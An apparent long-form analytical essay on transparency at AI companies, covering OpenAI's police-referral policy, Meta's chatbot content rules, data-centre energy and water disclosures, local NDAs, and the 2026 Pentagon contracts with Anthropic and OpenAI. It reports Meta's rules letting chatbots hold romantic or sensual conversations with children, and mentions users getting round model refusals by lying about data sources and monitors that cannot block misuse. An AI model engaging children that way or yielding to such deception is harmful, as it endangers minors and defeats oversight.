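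Protecting users' privacy also doesn't require OpenAI to keep its rules vague. Geist thinks companies should have to fully disclose their standards for contacting the police and publish the number of referrals every year, neither of which would expose any user's conversations. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" in her letter, but gave no figures and no date for publishing them.

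### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and tell a child they were attractive. It could not describe sexual acts to a child during role-play or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

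Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that such conversations should never have been allowed, and that Meta had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Error is hard to accept as the full explanation, because the document drew a careful line between what a chatbot could and could not say to a child, and three departments had approved it. The document also said that its rules did not describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. That caveat is fair for rules meant to set an outer limit, but that limit is what a parent would most want to know.

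In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta tightened its controls but dismissed the tests as "so manufactured" that the situation was hypothetical. The tests and Meta's rules did not cover exactly the same behavior, because the newspaper had tested for sexual content and the rules forbade the most explicit kind. Still, parents who trusted Meta's answer would not have guessed that it had written guidance on romantic conversations with their children.

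After the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and later announced parental controls. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

That month Reuters also described internal Meta messages from New Mexico's lawsuit accusing the company of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. In early 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI companions portrayed as under 18. According to notes of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted the rules on companions to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. According to other messages, he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. The notes are colleagues'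 summaries and may misstate his views, but they show that Meta's leaders were discussing romance, sex and minors well over a year before the company called its written rules a mistake.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. Meta said it would appeal. The trial was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict is weak evidence about chatbots.

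The evidence of what Zuckerberg had been told about Instagram is more direct. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he had emailed the results of an internal survey to Zuckerberg and other executives two years earlier. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. In its public safety reports, Meta instead emphasised the share of viewed content that broke its rules. That figure was far smaller, and readers could learn little from it about what strangers send to children in private messages.

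### Why the gap is clearer at Meta

Meta's own rules contradicted its spokesman's account of its policies, and nobody disputes that the document is real. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's leaders followed the rule that the company later published in outline. They may have misjudged the danger, but the company's lapses in candour were staying silent about the closed account until a newspaper found out and leaving the staff's objections out of its letter to the minister.

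OpenAI's leaders had a more specific warning, though, because their staff were worried about one identifiable person, while Meta's rules concerned children in general. That makes the June decision harder to forgive if the released conversations turn out to be as alarming as some employees thought.

Publishing the rules would probably have helped in both cases. Canadians could have debated OpenAI's threshold before the shooting, and many might have supported it for the reasons Geist gives. Meta could hardly have defended its rules in public, and it deleted the worst passages soon after a reporter asked about them.

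## Published and withheld figures on energy and water

Companies should find it easier to be candid about electricity and water use than about violence, because they can measure it without guessing what a user intends. The firms that run data centres, the warehouses of computers behind AI services, know far more than outsiders about what those buildings use. They have published some figures, and a leaked document shows that Amazon decided to withhold others.

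A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 100-watt television uses 100 watt-hours every hour. A kilowatt-hour is 1,000 watt-hours and a megawatt-hour is a million. Engineers usually describe a data centre's size by the maximum power it can draw, in megawatts. One that draws a steady megawatt uses 24 megawatt-hours a day.

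Water figures are more confusing, because many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and the power stations that supply their electricity also use water. A company may also report either all the water it withdraws from pipes and rivers or only the part it consumes, which evaporates and can't be used again locally.

### Altman's figure and Google's measurement

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay about superintelligence, Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water, or about 0.32 millilitres. He gave both figures in a parenthesis and did not say how OpenAI had reached them.

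In his blog post *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, David Mytton welcomed Altman's figure but noted that Altman hadn't said which model he meant, whether a "query" was one question or a whole conversation, or whether he had counted cooling. Altman also didn't say whether his water figure included the water power stations use. It probably doesn't, because his two figures imply just under a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, and American power stations alone average more than four.

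The energy figure is at least plausible. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group outside the company, estimated that a typical ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

Two months after Altman's essay, Google published a much fuller account of its chatbot, Gemini. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power that Gemini's machines drew in normal service and divided it by the number of prompts. They found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 58% of this, and their supporting processors and memory used 25%. The rest went to machines kept idle in case of a surge and to overhead such as cooling. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given a figure of 0.10 watt-hours.

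The energy figure excludes model training, internet connections outside Google's network, and users' own phones and computers. It also covers only text, not image or video generation. The water figure, 0.26 millilitres or about five drops, counts only what Google's data centres consume on site.

The table shows both companies' figures alongside earlier estimates that Elsworth and colleagues collected. Mistral is a French AI company. Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, co-wrote the study of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

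| Estimate | Energy | Water | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 mL | Not stated |
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | Answering prompts; on-site water only |
| Epoch AI, typical ChatGPT prompt | 0.3 Wh | – | Outside estimate for the model GPT-4o |
| Mistral, typical answer | – | 45 mL | Life-cycle assessment |
| Ren and colleagues, GPT-3 answer | – | 10 to 50 mL | On-site and power-station water |

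Ren told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information", meaning the water used at power stations. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, replied that Google says plainly in its paper that it counts only water in data centres. He also worked out the missing amount. American power stations use an average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour of data-centre electricity, which adds about 1.1 millilitres to a prompt of 0.24 watt-hours. The total is then about 1.3 millilitres, five times Google's figure but still tiny. (Masley rounded the energy up and got 1.6.)

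Ren has a stronger case about how Google compared its figure with his. Elsworth and colleagues called their result "orders of magnitude less" than estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres, although Ren's estimate included water used by power stations and theirs did not. They also used the top of his range, while his average for American data centres was 16.9 millilitres, as Masley notes. On Google's comparison, Gemini uses about 190 times less water than Ren had estimated for GPT-3, but on a like-for-like comparison it uses about 13 times less.

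Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt also depends on an accounting choice. Google used a "market-based" method, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. In 2024 that put its electricity at 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, against 345 grams for the grids its data centres draw from. Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use* reports that critics wanted Google to use the second figure, which would roughly triple the emissions per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues published both rates, so readers can calculate the higher estimate.

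Jae-Won Chung, who helps run a public ranking of AI models' energy use, called Google's paper "the most comprehensive analysis so far" (Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data*). Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, was happy that Google had published it but still wanted a standard test for all companies. Google did not disclose how many prompts Gemini receives each day, so outsiders can't work out its total energy use.

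Google was therefore candid about its method but much less candid about its total energy and water use. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told Crownhart that people "shouldn't have major concerns" about the energy or water Gemini uses, because a prompt uses about as much energy as watching a few seconds of television. That is good advice for somebody deciding whether to use a chatbot, but a town deciding whether to supply a data centre needs to know the total.

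### What a per-query average leaves out

If people send ChatGPT 2.5 billion queries a day and each query uses 0.34 watt-hours, the queries use 850 megawatt-hours a day in total. That is an average draw of about 35 megawatts.

A large data centre can draw several hundred megawatts, so one of 350 megawatts could handle all those queries with a tenth of its power. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is already planning beyond the original 10-gigawatt target for Stargate, its data-centre programme. That target is about 280 times the 35 megawatts needed for the queries. Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's computing, said that "if anything, we should have bought a lot more".

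Altman's figure could still be true, because much of the new capacity is for future growth, and training new models takes a great deal of computing that isn't part of answering queries. The figure also dates from before GPT-5. Agents, video generators, and reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering, use more energy than the models of a few years ago.

A small number of heavy tasks can use more electricity than billions of light ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people also gave ChatGPT 20 million agent tasks a day, each using 100 watt-hours. Those tasks would be less than 1% of all requests but would use 2,000 megawatt-hours, more than twice as much as the ordinary queries. OpenAI's average would rise from 0.34 to about 1.1 watt-hours if it counted the tasks as queries, but 0.34 would still be accurate if it left them out.

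Google's median would hardly change in either case. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. The median therefore describes a typical prompt well, but it is a poor guide to total energy use, which depends on those demanding prompts.

Outside estimates vary too much to fill the gap. Peters (2025) cites one that puts GPT-5 at up to 40 watt-hours per prompt. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that would mean an average draw of more than 4,000 megawatts instead of 35. The estimate used no internal data and may be far too high, but OpenAI has given outsiders little they could use to correct it.

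Efficiency per prompt is also a poor guide to whether a company's footprint is growing. Google calculates that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) adds that Google's overall emissions rose 11% in 2024, although emissions from data-centre energy fell 12%.

### Altman's 2026 remarks on water and energy

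Altman went further in a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express during the AI summit in India. "Water is totally fake; it used to be true," he said, as quoted by Business Today (2026). He said OpenAI's data centres used to cool by evaporation but no longer did, and called an internet claim that each query takes 17 gallons of water "totally insane".

Altman was right to reject the figure of 17 gallons per query, which is about 64 litres and more than 1,000 times the top of Ren's range. He also had a point about newer cooling systems. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's complex in Abilene, Texas, recirculates its water in a closed loop and needs 8 million gallons to fill it at the start. That isn't much for a one-off fill. It equals the water used by about 95 billion queries on Altman's own 2025 figure, or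 38 days of queries at 2.5 billion a day.

But "totally fake" is wrong, because power stations use water however a data centre cools itself, and cooling without evaporation often takes more electricity. Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites a report by the water technology company Xylem and a research firm, which found that 56% of data centres worldwide still use evaporative cooling in some form. Altman was speaking about OpenAI's sites, but many listeners would have taken him to mean the whole industry. His figure from eight months earlier implied nearly a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, close to the rate at Google, which often uses water for cooling. OpenAI may have changed its cooling since then, but if so, it could have published a new figure.

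Altman was more candid about electricity. According to Ammon News' *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot*, he said it was fair to worry about AI's energy consumption, "not per query, but in total", and that the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. In saying this, he conceded the main weakness of the figure he had published, which covered only a single query.

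He then complained that critics compare the energy for training an AI with what a person needs to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing about 20 years of food. He thought a trained AI probably already used no more energy per answer than a person. That is plausible for short questions. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, so 0.34 watt-hours would sustain them for roughly 13 seconds, less time than most people need to draft a letter. But people eat whether or not they use ChatGPT, so the electricity for AI adds to the energy they already use.

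Altman discussed water again on the *Sources* podcast later in 2026, saying that about 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond. He was citing the number from memory and admitted it could be off, according to Free Press Journal. If he was still using 0.32 millilitres per query, the almond would take about 12 litres. Including power-station water at the American average would reduce the figure to about 6,500 queries per almond. Each query would still use a trivial amount of water, but the experts consulted for Abridged's *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026) said that public data were too sparse to verify his claim.

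### Amazon's leaked plan for its water figures

The clearest evidence of a company withholding an environmental figure comes from Amazon, whose cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), owns more data centres than any other company. In October 2025 The Guardian and the investigative outlet SourceMaterial reported on an internal Amazon strategy document from October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The document covers all of AWS's computing, of which AI is only a part.

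AWS was about to launch a campaign called Water Positive, promising to "return more water than it uses by 2030". According to SourceMaterial's *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* (2025), staff projected that its data centres would use 7.7 billion gallons a year by 2030 and planned to cut this to 4.9 billion. They measured progress against the 7.7 billion figure, which left out water used at power stations. Including that water, they wrote, "would double the size and budget" of the campaign without reducing any meaningful risk, since customers and the media were not asking about it.

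They also advised against publishing even the smaller figure. They called releasing volumes "a one-way door" and recommended it only if regulators required it or if the lack of data undermined the campaign. One of the hostile headlines they anticipated was "Amazon hides its water consumption behind AWS".

Some reports compare the data centres' 7.7 billion gallons with a far larger total for all of Amazon. TRT World, following The Guardian, gives that total as 105 billion gallons, but SourceMaterial says the whole company withdrew about 10.5 billion in 2021. Both figures may be right. According to the document, indirect use, mostly irrigation for cotton and food that Amazon sells, makes up roughly 90% of the company's footprint, so direct use of 10.5 billion gallons would fit a total of about 105 billion. Most of the larger figure would then be water for crops, and comparing it with the data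 centres' use would greatly exaggerate what AWS left out of its target.

An Amazon spokeswoman, Margaret Callahan, called the document "obsolete" and said that it "completely misrepresents Amazon's current water usage strategy". She would not say which parts were out of date. She pointed out that other companies don't count power-station water either, and said that AWS had cut its water use per unit of electricity by 40% since 2021. Ren told SourceMaterial that environmental scientists normally count both direct water use and power-station water.

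Callahan is right that a planning document may not reflect a final decision, but Amazon did what its staff had recommended, and AWS was still not publishing its total water use three years later. Staff wrote the document to plan a campaign, before any dispute about it, and openly discussed how disclosure would affect Amazon's reputation. The leak shows that Amazon promised to return more water than it used while deciding not to tell the public how much it used. It does not show that Amazon published a false number. No comparable document has surfaced about energy or water at OpenAI or Google.

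### The figures Amazon published in 2026

In June 2026 Amazon reported that its data centres had withdrawn about 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and that use had fallen 2% at the sites it owns and operates. Google, Meta and Microsoft had been reporting company totals since at least 2020. Latitude Media points out that Amazon published no figures for earlier years, so readers cannot check the reported decline.

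The new total gives some support to Callahan's claim that the document was out of date, since water use would have to triple in five years to reach the old projection. Amazon also appears to use water very efficiently compared with its competitors. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* puts Amazon's water use at 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.15 at Google, and says that Amazon cools with air 90% of the time.

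That efficiency makes the missing power-station water more important. At the American average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating Amazon's electricity would use almost 40 times as much water as cooling its computers. The true ratio is probably lower, because wind and solar farms need little water and many of Amazon's sites are outside the United States. Amazon's staff expected only a doubling in 2022. Still, a company that switches from water to air cooling can report much lower water use while using more electricity, and therefore more water at power stations.

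Some of the remaining uncertainty is unintentional. Ren told a science-writing conference in November 2025 that many data centres don't have a water meter, according to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI’s water use*. He also warned that national totals can mislead, because more than two-thirds of new American data centres since 2022 are in places where demand for water exceeds supply. A company could publish an accurate worldwide figure from which residents of a dry county would learn almost nothing about local water use.

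In June 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for data centres to be more transparent about their use of energy, water and land, as Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026) reports. Abridged reports that California's lawmakers have passed two bills to make data centres disclose more.

### Confidentiality agreements with local governments

Residents often can't get figures from their own officials, because data-centre builders ask local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) before sharing their plans. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed an NDA, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. In Wisconsin, a Wisconsin Watch investigation found that local governments had signed NDAs for four of seven major projects, including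 Meta's in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people. PBS Wisconsin's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* adds that officials kept the other three projects quiet without signing anything, so banning NDAs would not end the secrecy.

Builders have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that it can help them get better deals on land and subsidies, or make towns compete against each other. A landowner who learned that Meta wanted his field would raise the price. But a builder can keep its name secret while buying land without also keeping the project's water demand secret until the council votes. And a town competing for a project has an interest in knowing what the other town has offered.

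Unlike an unpublished sustainability figure, the agreements silence public officials as well as the company. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for Pennsylvania's news media association, told Spotlight PA (2026) that any attempt by a company to limit what officials can say about public business is "a red flag". However, the counts from Virginia and Wisconsin don't show what each agreement covered, and some may have protected only a company's name.

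Microsoft has promised to stop using such agreements with local governments, Spotlight PA reports, though other developers say they are common in their industries. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred state agencies from using them for data centres. Sun-Gazette (2026) asked his administration in writing what the order meant for towns, but the administration's answer covered only the state's own agreements. Nearly half of the municipalities in Pennsylvania's fast-track programme had signed such agreements with developers.

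Pima County, Arizona, has a sensible compromise. Its nondisclosure agreements expire 90 days before any public body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose all the details. Builders can still negotiate for land in private, and residents have time before the vote to find out how much power and water the project would use.

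## The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Outsiders can check even less about military work than about a data centre's water use, because governments classify much of it and rarely publish the contracts. In early 2026, however, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Over the next few days, private remarks by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei leaked, so readers could compare them with what each man was saying in public. AI companies would rather avoid the subject of military work, as Sarah Shoker complained.

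OpenAI and Google had both once restricted military work. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) attributes the change to competition. OpenAI said at the time that it wanted simple rules people could remember, and it kept a ban on developing weapons. Within days, OpenAI executive Anna Makanju said the company was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity software, which explained the change better than the wish for simple rules did.

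In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a company blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. They made a general case for working with armed forces but said little about which weapons Google might now help to build.

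### From ultimatum to agreement

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. These terms are among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

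That autumn, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might use an emergency law to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

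Amodei (2026) publicly refused the Pentagon's terms in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

That evening Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's red lines and would seek his own deal for classified work. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted both OpenAI and Google to accept "all lawful purposes" terms, as Elon Musk's xAI already had. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter the same day urging their executives to resist.

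On Friday Anthropic said that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that soon after Trump's order, Altman told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging. He announced the deal on X a few hours later.

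The United States attacked Iran within hours of the breakdown. OpenAI published extracts from its contract on Saturday and new wording on Monday 2 March. On Tuesday Altman faced his staff again, and Hegseth made his formal decision against Anthropic. On Wednesday The Information, a technology news site, published the memo Amodei had written the previous Friday. Amodei apologised on Thursday.

People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the leaked memo made officials more determined to carry out the threat. But Hegseth's decision dates from 3 March, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and the memo came out on 4 March. The leak cannot have caused the decision unless officials saw the memo early, though it may have made a later compromise harder.

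### Altman's public and private accounts

| Date | Text | Audience | On limits to military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Altman's announcement | Public | The Pentagon shares OpenAI's principles, and "we put them into our agreement" |
| 27 February | Amodei's memo | More than 2,000 Anthropic staff | Safeguards like OpenAI's are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" |
| 3 March | Altman's staff meeting | OpenAI staff | OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" |
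| 5 March | Amodei's apology | Public | The memo's tone was wrong; operational decisions belong to the military |

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'* (2026), an ABC report, quotes Altman telling employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." This doesn't contradict his announcement, because a contract can forbid whole kinds of use and still leave the government to decide whom to attack. Amodei had said much the same in public on 26 February. But Altman's announcement mentioned the prohibitions and not that OpenAI would have no say over a strike it considered wrong. He was plainer about this in private, so the announcement mildly understated the limits on OpenAI's control.

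According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he also reassured staff by saying that government agencies could not force a model to do a task it refused, and warned that a rival, apparently xAI, might tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

OpenAI left a more important worry out of its public account. Goldman reports that at the meeting on 27 February, staff heard that concern about foreign surveillance was the hardest part of the deal for the company's leaders. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three red lines. The one on surveillance covers only people in the United States, and the page does not mention the leaders' concern about people elsewhere. The leaders may have had good reasons for accepting foreign surveillance, since intelligence agencies exist to spy on adversaries, but people outside the United States might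 have liked to know that the leaders found this difficult.

OpenAI's limit on weapons became looser between Altman's memo and the contract. On 26 February he told staff that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for "autonomous lethal weapons". In his announcement the next day he promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which a commander could satisfy by taking responsibility for a drone that chose its own targets. The published contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Yet on the same page OpenAI gives its red line as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which is much stricter.

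### Which of Amodei's accusations held up

Amodei wrote his memo before OpenAI had published any of the contract, so he was judging it from Altman's posts, what he had heard, and his own negotiations with the same officials. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes the memo more extensively than any other published source.

He was largely right about weapons. He wrote that the Pentagon's policy on human control dated from the Biden administration and that Hegseth could change it by himself, so it was not "a real constraint". OpenAI answered that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, and that later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this only in part. It cites a Pentagon directive dated 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy"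 without a date. A court might apply the date to both sentences, but OpenAI could have made this clear by adding a few words.

OpenAI also argued that its models would run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment rules out a drone carrying its own copy of the model, but it may not rule out a model in a data centre choosing targets and sending them to weapons over a network.

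On surveillance, Amodei was right about the first version of the contract but less right about the second. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the existing laws. It did not mention commercially purchased data, the loophole Amodei had described in his public refusal. OpenAI nevertheless assured readers that the contract made "explicit" that lawful use did not include mass domestic surveillance, and two days later it announced new language to make the ban explicit.

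The new language prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this "a significant improvement" on surveillance but said it did not address autonomous weapons. Lawyers had doubts about words such as "deliberate". An analyst searching a purchased file of phone locations for one foreign suspect might collect the movements of thousands of Americans without setting out to monitor any of them.

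Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which he found very suspicious. If Amodei's account is accurate, it is odd that officials accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data three days later. Public criticism may have changed their minds, or the word "deliberate" may have made OpenAI's clause easier to accept.

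Amodei's figure of 80% theatre is a guess that nobody can test, but he gave sensible technical reasons for it. A model can't determine whether a person will review its answer before somebody fires a weapon, or whether the data it is analysing describes Americans or foreigners. Users can also get round its refusals, sometimes just by lying about where the data came from. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI 158 The Department of War*, 2026) found most of this correct but thought Amodei was too dismissive, because OpenAI's monitoring could deter officials from attempting violations even if it caught only some of them.

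That defence depends on OpenAI having firm rights to monitor, but it was still settling the details in the first week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites a report that nobody had formally signed the revised agreement by 3 March. The next day Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy in the United States, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI had already told the public it was "confident that this cannot happen", referring to both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It should have finished the negotiations before saying so.

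Amodei's weakest accusation was that many of Altman's statements were "straight up lies". Altman's memo of 26 February told employees both that he shared Anthropic's red lines and that he was looking for a deal, so he was not hiding the talks from them. The memo also reached the press before the deal was done, although Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Altman surprised many people by saying he shared the red lines, then turned out to have been negotiating a deal of his own. OpenAI's claims about its contract were too strong, but to call them lies, Amodei would have needed evidence that Altman knew they were too strong. Altman may have sincerely expected the technical safeguards to make up for loose wording.

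OpenAI's statement on 28 February that "We don't know why Anthropic could not reach this deal" is harder to defend. The day before, according to Goldman's source, an OpenAI national security official had told staff that Anthropic's relationship with the government broke down because Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts. OpenAI may not have known which clause ended the talks, but it gave its staff an explanation that it did not give the public.

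Amodei wrote that OpenAI accepted the deal because its leaders "cared about placating employees", as quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*. He offered no inside evidence, and some employees were not placated. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, posted that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", and a colleague wanted independent lawyers to examine the new wording. Altman was equally candid in public and with staff about how he had handled the deal. He conceded in a message he shared publicly that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and he told the staff meeting that rushing it had been a mistake.

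### What the memo and the apology reveal about Amodei

Amodei often writes long notes to his staff, and *Dario's big leak* (Heath, 2026) found only one earlier leak, so Amodei probably didn't expect outsiders to read this memo. But he did hope it would influence them. He wrote that his main concern was to stop Altman's account from convincing OpenAI's employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch". The memo was partly campaign material for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, so it is weaker evidence of his private judgement than a technical note would be.

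In his public apology of 5 March, Amodei called the memo an "out-of-date assessment of the current situation", but he did not say that any of its claims about OpenAI's contract were false. He wrote that Anthropic and the Pentagon had "much more in common" than they had differences, which he had also said at an investor event two days earlier, before the leak. In the memo, he had told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He made the conflict sound much milder in public, though both accounts may have been sincere, since he could share the Pentagon's aims and still think that politics had spoiled the talks.

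Amodei also described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive. Michael then posted that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). The court record shows that Pentagon officials kept pursuing a contract after they had punished the company, and told it "we are very close here", which supports Amodei's account of the days before the apology. Michael's post could also have been accurate if the talks had ended before he posted.

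The most useful part of the memo for the public was its account of why technical safeguards often fail in military work. Amodei left it out of his statements of 26 February and 5 March. The weaknesses he described also affect Claude, so being candid about them would have hurt Anthropic too.

### How openly Anthropic described Claude's military work

Anthropic had not hidden its work for the military. In his February statement, Amodei said that the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and boasted that Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks. Some OpenAI employees complained, according to Gold, that Anthropic now looked heroic after years of Pentagon work that had drawn little scrutiny. Their complaint is a fair criticism of the press, but it does little to show that Anthropic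 lacked candour.

The description was vague, however. Goldman summarises a Washington Post report that the military used Claude within Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, to help identify and rank targets in Iran. "Operational planning" could cover this, but few readers would have guessed that it included helping to choose bombing targets. Anthropic declined to comment on reports of Claude's military use in Iran, and secrecy rules may have prevented it from doing so.

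Anthropic may also not have known the details of how the Pentagon used Claude. The district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its limits on that use and could not observe it directly. When Amodei told staff that "we've actually held our red lines with integrity", he could vouch for the contract's terms but not for whether soldiers and analysts obeyed them. His public refusal did not explain this. Anthropic's lack of control became prominent in court, where it helped the company because the government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery.

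It also gives some support to OpenAI's claim to have stronger safeguards than Anthropic. The military version of Claude had a monitoring system, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. If OpenAI did obtain the right to run its own filters and keep its own cleared staff involved, it had more ways to spot abuse than Anthropic did.

Amodei's public claim that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" is also in dispute. In September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) referred to a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. Asking what a contract covers is different from objecting to an operation, but an official busy with one might not have noticed the difference. Mowshowitz suspected a misunderstanding behind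 a similar story about the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials told Axios in February that they feared Anthropic might raise questions at critical moments, which the company denied.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws against it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting as individuals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

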